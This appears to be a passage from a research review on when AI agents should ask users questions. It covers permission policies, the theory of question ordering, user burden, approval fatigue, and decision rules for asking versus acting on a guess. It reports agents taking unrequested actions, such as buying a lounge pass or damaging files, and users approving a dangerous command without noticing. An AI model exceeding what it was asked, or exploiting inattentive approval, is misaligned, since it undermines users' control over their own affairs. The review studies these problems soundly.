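Users could reduce the number of questions by setting rules in advance, but they seem reluctant to commit themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and a second did so only for actions that a model flagged. A third set their own rules for spending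 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", which correspond closely to free, unknown and locked.

| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

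The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most features unknown. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, so 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group had the user's explicit approval.

These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but the user may still have welcomed it. The assistant asked 31 people in this group whether it should call the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. But a guarantee that the agent changes only what the user allows is worth less if people say yes without much thought.

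*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems that also examines five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents' only alternative to constant permission requests tends to be letting an AI model decide, which users can't always control. Planning ahead might reduce the number of requests without taking the decision away from the user. The assistant in Yan's study asks about each action when it comes up, so it could get permission to move a box and only then find out that the door behind it is locked. Zhang and colleagues' robot compares routes before it sets off and asks about the door first.

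## How few questions can be enough, and how hard is it to find them?

In one of Mechergui and Sreedharan's Rover problems, the agent met the user's true goal without asking about any of the 69 unstated facts or finding out what that goal was. Working out exactly what the user wants (identification) generally takes many more questions than finding one plan that is sure to satisfy them (certification).

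With n unstated facts, there are 2^n possible true goals. Each yes-or-no answer splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and in the worst case the true goal is in the larger one, so at least half the candidates remain. Identifying the true goal can therefore take n questions or more, even if the agent can ask broader questions such as "do you want any of these five things?" If it can ask only about single facts, it needs n questions for every user, because skipping a fact leaves two possible goals that differ only in that fact. In the Rover problem, identifying the true goal would have taken 69 questions.

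Certification can also take n questions. Suppose a user might want honey, lemon or milk in their tea, and the kitchen has run out of all three. If the user says yes to any ingredient, the agent knows it can't satisfy them and stops. But a user who is happy with plain tea has to say no three times. After two answers they might still want the third ingredient, so no method can stop sooner. With n missing ingredients, this user has to answer n questions.

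Computer scientists study certification as stochastic Boolean function evaluation. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) describes a version in which a formula has n hidden true-or-false inputs. Input i costs c_i to read and is true with probability p_i. The aim is to find out, at the lowest average cost, whether the formula is true, stopping once the unread inputs can't change the result. A doctor choosing which tests to order faces the same problem. For our agent, each input is whether the user wants a particular fact, reading it means asking a question, and the formula is "no plan can satisfy this user".

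With this formula, a plan for a demanding user also satisfies anyone who wants less, so once the agent knows that the formula is false, it has a single safe plan. Some formulas lack this structure. For example, *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem* (2025) points out that determining whether an odd number of inputs are true always requires reading every input.

A set of answers that settles the formula is a certificate. The agent can't stop until it has one, so the smallest certificate for a given user is a lower limit on the number of questions. Even the best method usually needs more, because it doesn't know in advance which answers will make up the certificate. Deshpande and colleagues describe a type of case where the gap is large. Suppose there are 100 things the agent can't provide, and the chances that the user wants them are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/101. The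 user almost certainly wants at least one, and a single "yes" is then a certificate. The smallest certificate averages just under 2 answers, but the best possible order of questions takes 5.2 on average. As more such things are added, the average smallest certificate stays below 2 answers, while the average number of questions grows without limit.

### The average and the worst case

The order that needs the fewest questions on average can have a longer worst case than another order. Suppose a robot has three routes to a switch. Route A crosses carpets 1 and 2, route B crosses carpets 2 and 3, and route C crosses carpets 3 and 4. The chance that the user lets the robot dirty a carpet is 0.5 for carpet 1, 0.9 for carpets 2 and 4, and 0.1 for carpet 3. The following figures were worked out by hand for a robot that chooses its later questions as well as possible.

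| First question | Average number of questions | Most questions it could need |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet 1 | 2.11 | 4 |
| Carpet 2 | 2.46 | 3 |

If the user allows carpet 1, the robot asks about carpet 2, and a likely "yes" opens route A. If the user forbids carpet 1, the robot asks about carpet 3, and a likely "no" closes both remaining routes. In either case it usually stops after two questions. But if the user allows carpets 1 and 3 and forbids carpet 2, the robot also has to ask about carpet 4.

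Starting with carpet 2 avoids this. If the user allows it, the robot needs just one more carpet, either 1 or 3, so carpet 4 no longer matters. If the user forbids it, only route C is left. Either way, the robot has at most two more questions to ask.

The average number of questions is the natural measure for an agent that does many tasks. The worst case matters more if a user will tolerate only a fixed number, and calculating it doesn't require probabilities.

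### What the hardness proof covers

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that their goal-alignment problem is "at least PSPACE-hard". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

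The proof turns an arbitrary planning problem, with goal G, into a goal-alignment problem:

1. The agent's model is the original planning problem, and the user's true goal is G.
2. The user believes that the agent has an extra action, which it can take at any time and which makes all of G true at once.
3. The user's plan consists of this one action.
4. The agent may ask as many questions as there are facts in the model.

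The agent can satisfy this user only if the original planning problem has a solution, so a fast method for goal alignment would also solve planning problems quickly.

The proof is sound, but because of step 4, the theorem doesn't show that it is hard to choose good questions. An agent that may ask about every fact can learn G exactly, so the only difficulty is finding a plan. The proof works even if the agent has no questions to ask. Suppose the user states G in full and believes that no facts are true at the start. The expected end state is then G itself, so there is nothing to ask about, but the problem is still as hard as planning.

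### Choosing the questions

Even with a perfect planner that could instantly identify which combinations of facts were achievable, the agent would still have to decide what to ask. As in Tulli and colleagues' query MDP, n facts allow 3^n states of knowledge. The exact method that Zhang and colleagues use as a benchmark works through these states to find the best next question in each. There are 6,561 states with 8 facts and about 31 billion with 22 facts, which is about the number of facts in Mechergui and Sreedharan's Driverlog problems.

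A large number of states doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) gives the classic result on this point. *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) describes the problem as arranging a list of yes-or-no tests in a tree that identifies each item in a list with the fewest tests on average. Because this problem is NP-complete, a method that always solved it quickly would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

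An agent faces this problem when it has a short list of possible goals and wants to know which one is right. The obvious approach is to ask the question that splits the remaining list most evenly. Garey and Graham (1974) showed that this can be worse than the best strategy by an arbitrarily large factor, even if all the goals are equally likely. Adler and Heeringa later proved that with n goals, it takes on average at most ln n + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, or about four times as many for 20 goals.

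However, these results are about identification. If the agent considers all 2^n combinations and each question asks about a single fact, identification takes n questions in any order, so there is nothing to optimise. Showing that certification is hard requires a separate proof. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen, 2026) provides one, proving that calculating the lowest possible average cost is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the combinations of inputs that make a formula true.

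The proof starts with any formula that has n inputs, each equally likely to be true or false, and adds an input z, so that the new formula is true only when both the old formula and z are true. Reading z costs 2^n, while reading all the other inputs together costs at most a half, so it is best to read z only after finding that the old formula is true. If N of the 2^n combinations make it true, this happens with probability N/2^n and adds N to the average cost. The lowest average cost is then between N and N + 0.5, and rounding it down gives N. The result also holds for formulas with the helpful property described earlier, since counting the combinations that make them true is already hard and adding z preserves the property.

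This proof relies on one question costing far more than the others, so it doesn't cover an agent whose questions all cost the same. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of 20 years of research, describes an IT administrator who checks the links in a network one at a time to see whether an attacker could get through. This problem is #P-hard even when all the checks cost the same and all the links are equally likely to exist. It is much like a robot's search for a permitted route, except that the administrator stops after a fixed number of checks, even without an answer.

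In practice, exact methods work for small problems. Zong and colleagues tested theirs on random formulas, with a limit of two hours and 16 GB of memory for each. With 15 inputs, the fastest version took about two and a half minutes on average. It couldn't reliably handle more than 16 inputs on hard formulas, or 19 on easier ones. A faster search that considered only the three most promising inputs at each step produced orders that were at most about 30% worse than the best.

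They also applied the exact method to a decision tree for diagnosing heart disease, which they converted into a formula with 16 inputs. Tests would cost an average of $236.40 with the original tree and $137.40 with the best order, which took just under 14 minutes to find. The original tree wasn't designed to keep costs down, so the saving would probably be smaller compared with a sensible low-cost order.

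### Problems with a simple best order

For some kinds of problem, the best order of questions is easy to find. The table shows results from Ünlüyurt and from Deshpande and colleagues, applied to an agent that counts every question equally.

| The task is impossible if the user wants | Order of questions |
|---|---|
| Anything on a list | Most likely wish first |
| Everything on a list | Least likely wish first |
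| At least k of the n things on a list | A fast method finds the best order |
| Things that together take more time than the agent has | Finding the best order is NP-hard, but a fast method takes at most three times the minimum average |

The first row covers the earlier example of the out-of-reach top shelf, and the second covers the single lemon. If some questions cost more than others, the agent asks them in increasing order of c_i/p_i in the first row and c_i/(1 − p_i) in the second.

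For the third row, suppose the user might want any of five chores and the robot has time for two. Three "yes" answers would show that the task is impossible, and three "no" answers would show that it is possible. The best first question is about the chore ranked third by likelihood, because it is the only one among both the three most likely and the three least likely wishes.

All these rules assume that the answers are independent. If the answers are correlated, finding the best order is NP-complete even for the first two rows, although a fast method needs, on average, at most four times as many questions as the best order. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (2026) studies more complicated formulas with correlated answers, where both the formula and the correlations can make the problem hard.

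Ünlüyurt's review also covers what an agent loses by fixing the order of its questions in advance, as Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent does. For the problem in the third row of the table, a fixed order can be within a constant factor of the best adaptive policy, but it can do much worse when there are several ways to succeed. For example, suppose each route needs separate permissions, and the user is equally likely to grant or refuse each one. As the number of permissions n grows, the ratio between the best fixed order and the best adaptive policy can grow in proportion to log n.

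### When greedy questioning is good enough

Most practical methods are greedy, which means that they ask whichever question promises the most immediate progress. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify conditions under which this approach can't be too far from the best. The main one is that the expected progress from a question never increases as more answers come in:

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ ⊆ ψ′

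Here e is a question, ψ is the set of answers so far, ψ′ contains those answers and possibly more, and Δ is the expected progress from asking e next. A measure of progress that meets this condition is called adaptive submodular.

The simplest measure of progress, which is 1 if the agent can stop and 0 if it can't, fails the condition. Suppose the kitchen is out of honey and milk, and there is a 50% chance that the user wants each. If the agent asks about milk first, it has a 50% chance of being able to stop. If it has already heard "no" about honey, the same question is certain to let it stop, so the expected progress rises from 0.5 to 1. Golovin and Krause show that without the condition, some problems are so hard that no fast method can guarantee a result even close to the best, under standard assumptions about computation.

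Zhang and colleagues' robot uses two better measures, the number of blocking sets and the number of routes that the answers have covered. They prove that both counts are adaptive submodular, so a question can only lose value over time, because earlier answers may already have covered some of the sets or routes it would have covered.

Golovin and Krause's guarantee for the average number of questions also requires that an answer never reduces the progress already made, that the agent can tell when it has finished, and that asking every question brings the measure to the same total, Q, for every user. If the measure takes only whole-number values and meets a stronger form of the submodularity condition, greedy questioning takes at most (ln Q + 1)² times the minimum average number of questions. The original paper gave the bound without the square, but Nan and Saligrama found a mistake in the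 proof in 2017. The corrected version leaves open whether the square is necessary.

The worst case has a separate bound, ln(Q/δ) + 1, where δ is the probability of the least likely full set of answers. With eight facts and even odds on each, δ is 1/256, so the factor is at least 6.5. The guarantees also allow for some error in the agent's estimates. For example, the bounds double if the agent always picks a question that offers at least half the expected progress of the best one.

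Neither of the robot's two counts has the required fixed total, because the robot can cover all the blocking sets only if a safe route exists, and all the routes only if no safe route exists. Zhang and colleagues have no guarantee for the score that combines the two counts and leave finding one to future work.

An earlier result by Deshpande and colleagues suggests a solution, which is to multiply what remains of the two counts instead of adding the progress on each. For the robot, this would be the number of uncovered blocking sets times the number of uncovered routes. The product reaches zero as soon as either number does, so the total reduction is the same for every user. If the answers are independent, always asking the question that is expected to reduce the product most takes at most 2(ln P + 1) times the minimum average, where P is the most that one answer can reduce the product. Their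 proof doesn't depend on the one that contained the mistake.

The robot can still choose poorly under this guarantee. In the earlier example with door d2 and two boxes, the product starts at 4. If the door has a 0.9 chance of being free and each box has a 0.1 chance, the expected reduction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 for the door and 2 for either box. The robot asks about the door first, the same mistake it makes with the added score. As a result, it needs 30% more questions than the minimum average, while the guarantee allows nearly five times the minimum.

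For slightly larger problems, the guarantee can be useless. Suppose there are four routes, each of which needs two permissions of its own. A blocking set contains one permission from each route, so there are 16 blocking sets and the product starts at 64. One "yes" can halve it, which makes P equal to 32 and the guaranteed factor 8.9. But there are only eight permissions to ask about, so even a robot that asked about all of them would take no more than eight times the minimum.

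## What does a question cost the person who answers it?

So far, the cost of questioning has mostly been a count of questions. Tulli and colleagues' formula is slightly more flexible, because the cost C(s) can differ from one question to another. But C(s) depends only on what the agent asks about, so it stays the same whether the user is idle or on the phone, and whether they have already answered no questions or thirty. Answering a question takes a person time and effort, and may interrupt something else. Too many questions can also irritate people, and they may stop thinking about their answers.

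### Choosing between two robots

Tulli and colleagues tested whether people prefer an agent that asks only what it needs to. They recruited 54 people through the website Prolific and asked which of two robots they would buy. The XR35 asked about every possible location or action, while the ST55 asked a single question about a critical bottleneck the algorithm had identified.

Each participant considered one of two scenarios, chosen at random. In the first, they wanted a robot guide to take them to a museum, and expected to pass the port because they believed they could only get there by ferry. In the second, they wanted an office robot to make coffee, and expected dark roast from the shelf because they thought the robot couldn't open the fridge or pantry, where the light roast was. Participants went through each robot's questions and then watched a video of it doing the task.

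| Scenario | Questions from XR35 | Questions from ST55 | Chose ST55 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour guide | 22 | 1 | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 0.03 |
| Office coffee | 5 | 1 | 17 of 26 (65.4%) | 0.16 |
| Both together | | | 37 of 54 (68.5%) | 0.009 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if people had no preference. The overall result is unlikely to be chance, but the office result could be. With only 54 participants, the true share who prefer the ST55 could plausibly be from about 55% to 79%.

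Tulli and colleagues suggest that the preference was stronger in the tour scenario because 22 questions are more of a burden than five. However, the difference between the scenarios could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). The study shows that people tend to prefer one question to many, but not that they mind 22 questions more than five.

The participants' answers matched "optimal execution" 68.1% of the time, with an average of 4.08 mistakes per person. An answer counted as a mistake if it differed from what the robot would do in its best plan, even if it accurately reflected what the person wanted. For example, someone who asked for dark roast would be marked wrong if the robot's best plan used light roast. Between 96.4% and 100% of answers to questions about loading the coffee beans were mistakes, as were 85.7% of answers to a question about visiting one of the stations. Tulli and colleagues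 interpret these figures as a sign that people's understanding of the task differed sharply from the robot's model of it. They designed the scenarios to produce this difference, but confusing questions could have had the same effect on the answers.

The paper also reports fewer mistakes per person on the office questions (1.71) than on the navigation questions (2.37), and concludes that the office choices were probably clearer. But the XR35 asked only five office questions and 22 navigation questions, so the rate of mistakes per question was about three times as high in the office. Some of the percentages don't fit a group of 54. For example, 18.6% of participants reportedly made two mistakes or fewer and 42.4% made exactly four, which would be 11 and 25 people out of 59. The analysis of mistakes may include people whom the main analysis left out.

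The setting also limits what the study can show. The scenario gave participants their goal, and they lost nothing if the robot in the video missed the port. They also had to choose between two extremes, so someone who picked the ST55 might have preferred a robot that asked three questions. Almost a third preferred the thorough robot, possibly because a user who hears a single question can't see that the agent has already checked everything else. The paper doesn't report the reasons participants gave for their choice or their ratings of each robot on qualities such as competence and trust.

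### How many questions people will answer

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 participants described photographs so that an AI system could recreate them. An assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop whenever they liked. Although they expected a bonus for good results, they answered a median of three questions per picture, and five or fewer in about three quarters of the rounds.

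Few of the planning benchmarks would fit within that limit. Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent asked questions in 12 problems, averaging five or fewer in only two of them and 29.3 in the worst case. People might put up with more questions if they are yes-or-no, since those are quicker to answer than questions about a photograph. But if the user leaves after three questions, an agent that needs 29 answers can't guarantee its plan.

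Pranav M R and colleagues also compared two versions of their assistant, one of which they had trained to ask more useful questions.

| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Total time | 534 s | 440 s |

People using the trained assistant answered fewer questions and finished sooner, and the pictures came closer to the originals. However, people also read and wrote more text. Whether the trained assistant is less of a burden depends on whether we count questions, words or seconds. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that the three counts don't measure mental effort directly.

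A faster way of answering can even take more effort. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how they would like a kitchen robot to behave, such as how fast it should move and how close it should come. After watching videos of the robot, the participants tried three ways of answering and rated each with the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand and frustration, among other things.

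Participants took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a form and 6 minutes 16 seconds to comment freely, but they rated commenting as less demanding both mentally and physically. In the third method, they chose between pairs of robot behaviours, and covering everything required 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Ten people is a small sample, but the third method shows how burdensome exhaustive questioning can be for someone who finds every response physically tiring.

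### Interruptions

A question that takes five seconds to answer can disrupt a person's work for much longer if it arrives at a bad moment. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a display for people talking to voice assistants, summarises research on interruptions at work. People finish interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. After an alert, they often take many minutes to return to what they were doing. This is partly because they have to remember what they were trying to do, so a warning beforehand or a visible reminder helps them resume.

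The burden of a question also depends on the work it interrupts. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during design or security work. A single question could therefore take up more of a person's time than the 22 in the tour scenario. Interruptions between two parts of a task disrupt people less than those in the middle of a part, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Counting the Wait* (2026).

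An agent that works out all its questions before it acts can ask them right after the request, while the user is still thinking about the task. But if the planning takes several minutes, as it did with Tulli and colleagues' method on the largest grids, the user may be busy with something else by then, and the agent's first question would interrupt them.

Waiting until the user is free also has a drawback, as Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoAsk*. Their system helps a household robot learn about someone's belongings by sharing the view from the person's smart glasses. When the person pours coffee into a mug, for instance, the robot can ask whose mug it is and what they use it for. In a simulated home, 18 people tidied objects under three conditions: deciding for themselves what to teach the robot, answering its questions as they tidied, or answering them afterwards.

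Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three. When the robot asked the questions, people found it easier to know what it still had to learn. Questions during tidying interrupted some participants, while questions afterwards made them recall what they had been doing with each object. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked being asked during the task first, but others preferred to finish before answering. The best time to ask therefore varies from person to person, even for the same question.

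### What answering does to attention

Questions can also affect how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of them, an AI assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. The other half got recommendations straight away. Each participant saw three sets of recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated plainly in the instructions. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might get a plan that took two weeks.

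| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendations | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They were also more willing to accept its advice. This was partly reasonable, because the advice matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got options chosen at random. But they also accepted the flawed recommendations more often, even though those broke a stated requirement.

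People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the flaw was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Someone who had said they would install the lock themselves, for instance, might see that the plan respected this and overlook the late delivery. The comparison isn't perfect, because the part without a question contained a randomly chosen option, which may have given people another reason to look closely at it.

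The user doesn't notice this drawback and may even experience it as a benefit. It matters for planning agents because they never ask about a wish the user left out of both the request and the plan, such as milk in the tea. The user's last chance to notice the omission is when they review the agent's proposal, and a few sensible questions about tea leaves may persuade them that they needn't look closely.

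Zheng and colleagues review research on conversational search in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore a topic in depth and improved their results, while poor ones hindered their search. Another study they cite found that clarifying questions increased people's trust in the system but required more mental effort.

### When people stop reading the questions

People's answers may become less reliable when they are asked a long series of questions. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents that ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

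*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

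Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The company doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late could explain part of the drop. Still, 17% is a low rate even for people who had seen few requests, which suggests that repetition is only part of the problem.

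Some users avoid the questions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about what agents did to people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve every action automatically. According to the study, some users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In another 31 reports, the request didn't make clear what the user was agreeing to. It might show a script's name, for example, but not what the script would do.

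People may stay alert for longer when asked what they want, such as in their own tea, than when asked for approval. But both kinds of question can become monotonous. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's slowest Rover problem, a person would answer about 29 questions and say "no" to almost all of them, because the stated goal lacked only one fact. Out of habit, they might also say "no" to the one thing they wanted, and the agent's guarantee depends on that answer.

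### Difficulty and pointlessness

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a measure of burden that goes beyond counting. They charge each question q a basic cost of 1, plus a surcharge if it is hard to read and another if it isn't worth asking:

cost(q) = 1 + (1 − r(q)/20) + (1 − v(q)/10)

Here r(q) is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to understand and answer. The value v(q) runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it elsewhere, and is asking someone who can supply it. With these ranges, each question costs between 1 and 3 units. A language model gives both scores.

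Suppose a shop's assistant asks a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean. The question is easy to read, so it might score 18 for readability, but only 1 for value. It costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units. If the assistant instead asks whether a particular replacement would be acceptable, which only the customer can decide, the scores might be 18 and 9. That question costs 1.2 units, although a simple count of questions would weigh the two equally.

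To test the measure, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated customers. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. The value score alone matched their judgements 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions matched only 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. In another 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5% of judgements.

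These results suggest that people mind pointless questions more than long ones. However, the evidence comes from two people reading transcripts, not from customers answering the questions themselves. A question that a planning agent needs to ask can also seem pointless to the user. The robot in the tea example needs to know whether the user wants it to have used the ladder, but the question would seem strange to someone who only wants good tea. The agent could add a reason ("I can't climb the ladder, but I can reach the good leaves from the floor"), which would make the question longer but probably less annoying.

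### Grouping questions

An agent can ask fewer questions by combining several into one. If the robot asks "do you mind where the ladder ends up, or whether the cupboard door is open?", a "no" settles both points, but after a "yes" the robot has to ask what the user minds. Combining questions therefore works best for things the user probably doesn't care about.

The user has to think about every item in a message, so counting messages can understate the user's work. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues count a message as one question even if it contains several requests, although their readability score favours messages that ask for one thing. They suggest limits on individual questions within a message as a useful next step.

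Grouping may also help people judge what an agent intends to do. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since most single commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with. But they fit the idea that people think harder about one meaningful choice than about a long run of small ones. A planning agent could therefore show its whole plan and ask whether anything is missing or unwelcome, although users wouldn't mention anything they thought was unavoidable.

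### Reusing answers

Answering a question takes less effort per task when the agent can reuse the answer. Grover and colleagues' robot asks roughly nine questions about a user's beliefs, which is less than half a question per task when spread over 20 tasks. Hu and colleagues' robot also reuses answers, storing what it learns about a mug so that it can pick the right one on another morning.

Memory also helps within a single task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested an agent that checked each planned question against a record of what the user had already said. It reduced the burden on the user by about 13% compared with an agent under the same limit on questions, and did the task almost as well. The check removed 20% of the questions with the lowest value scores but only 5% of those with the highest. Without the record, the same kind of check removed good and bad questions alike. In online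 shopping, the agent with the record sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for things the customer had asked for, so it didn't ask about them.

Reusing an earlier answer is riskier when circumstances change. Someone who wants strong coffee every morning may not want it at night, and Yan notes that permission decisions often depend on context too. The earlier answer may also not have reflected a real preference. The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest that people who keep approving an agent's actions may be tired or in a hurry, so an agent that learns from those approvals could wrongly infer that they trust it.

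People can also grant more permission than they intend when they try to avoid being asked again. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of its command-line tool had created a standing rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, though it looks narrow, because the agent can write the programs itself.

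## When is acting on a guess better than asking?

An agent that requires a logical guarantee has to ask about the ladder even when it is 99% sure that the user doesn't care. An agent can instead ask only when it expects the answer to help the user more than the question inconveniences them, and otherwise act on its best guess.

### The rule for one preference

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether the user wants the teapot rinsed after the tea is made. Let p be the probability that they do. If the robot leaves the pot dirty and the user wanted it clean, the user loses L. If the robot rinses a pot the user didn't care about, it wastes h. If the robot asks, the user loses c, but the robot then does the right thing.

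| What the robot does | Expected cost | With p = 0.3, L = 10, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the preference | pL | 3 |
| Honours it without asking | (1 − p)h | 1.4 |
| Asks | c | c |

Without a question, the best the robot can do is the cheaper of the first two options. It should therefore ask only if

c < min(pL, (1 − p)h).

The right-hand side is the value of information, the most that a correct answer is worth, which here is 1.4. The robot should ask if a question carries a penalty of 1, but rinse the pot without asking if the penalty is 2. In the second case, asking would still be better than leaving the pot dirty, but rinsing is better than both.

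When asking carries a penalty of c = 1, a robot should ignore the preference if p is below c/L, or 10%, honour it if p is above 1 − c/h, or 50%, and ask in between. The answer is most useful when p is h/(L + h), or one in six, because ignoring and honouring the preference then have the same expected penalty. At that point the answer reduces the expected penalty by 1.67, so the robot should never ask about the pot if asking carries a larger penalty than that.

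Higher stakes don't necessarily make a question more valuable. If L rises from 10 to 1,000, ignoring the preference loses 300 on average, but rinsing the pot still loses only 1.4, so the answer is still worth 1.4. The robot has more reason to ask if the precaution can also lead to a large loss. With h at 200, the answer is worth 140.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's no-question test matches the rule when h is zero, since an agent that loses nothing by satisfying a possible wish has no reason to ask about it. The two approaches differ over the ladder, which the robot can't use. Its only alternative to ignoring the possible wish about the ladder is not to make the tea, so h is the value of the tea to a user who doesn't care about the ladder. If p is 0.01 and L is 10, the expected loss from ignoring the wish is 0.1, and the robot should make the tea without asking, even though it will be wrong one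 time in a hundred.

With 20 independent wishes of this kind, a question about any one of them is worth less than 1, but there is an 18% chance that the user wants at least one. The expected loss across all 20 is 2, so one question covering the whole list might be worthwhile.

### Guessing what an office worker wants

The idea goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut reads the email the user has open and estimates the probability that they want to schedule a meeting, which it learned to do from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then does nothing, asks, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment.

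For each option, LookOut works out an expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome to the user. For acting, this is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and the other two options have the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against p. The points where the best option changes are two thresholds, like the 10% and 50% for the teapot.

The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. LookOut should be surer before it opens a calendar for someone absorbed in other work, because an unwanted one is worse for them. It should act on weaker evidence when the user is in a hurry and a missed chance to help is worse. Users can also set the thresholds themselves, which is useful because the rule needs L, h and c on a common scale, and few people could say how many questions they would answer to avoid a dirty teapot.

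Horvitz also tries to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If LookOut can't tell which day an email refers to, it shows the most likely week and lets the user choose. If the user doesn't respond to a question, LookOut apologises and disappears. Horvitz explains this design but doesn't measure how often LookOut made the right choice.

LookOut makes one decision per email. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach to tasks with many steps. Its assistant watches a user whose goal it can't see and chooses actions that should minimize the total effort the task takes. The user's actions provide evidence about the goal, so the assistant can sometimes wait instead of asking.

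In a longer version, Fern and colleagues (2014) call this a hidden-goal MDP and prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even when the assistant's actions have deterministic outcomes. Their proof uses strange cases in which the user's behaviour reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

In an easier version of the problem, the assistant offers to help with what it thinks the user will do next. A useful offer earns a bonus of 1, and the user can ignore a useless one without penalty. An assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its average shortfall is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of uncertainty. For 16 equally likely goals, the entropy is four bits, so the assistant misses at most four bonuses on average, however long the task is. Guessing works well here because a refused offer carries no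 penalty and the assistant still learns something about the goal from it, much as it would from an answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' CLIPS belongs to the same tradition. To save computing, it chooses each action as though it will learn the goal right afterwards. An agent that assumes this never has a reason to ask a question, which is consistent with CLIPS not asking any.

### A cooking robot that weighs its questions

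BALI, the system from Ghose and colleagues that infers goals from speech and actions, does ask. If it is considering n possible goals, its rule for when to ask amounts to

H / log n > C(t), where H = −Σ p(g) log p(g).

H is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the goal g. The left-hand side is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when it considers all n goals equally likely. C(t) is the penalty for interrupting. After each question, it falls steadily to a minimum. Once the robot decides to ask, it picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, "warm or chilled?" distinguishes oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

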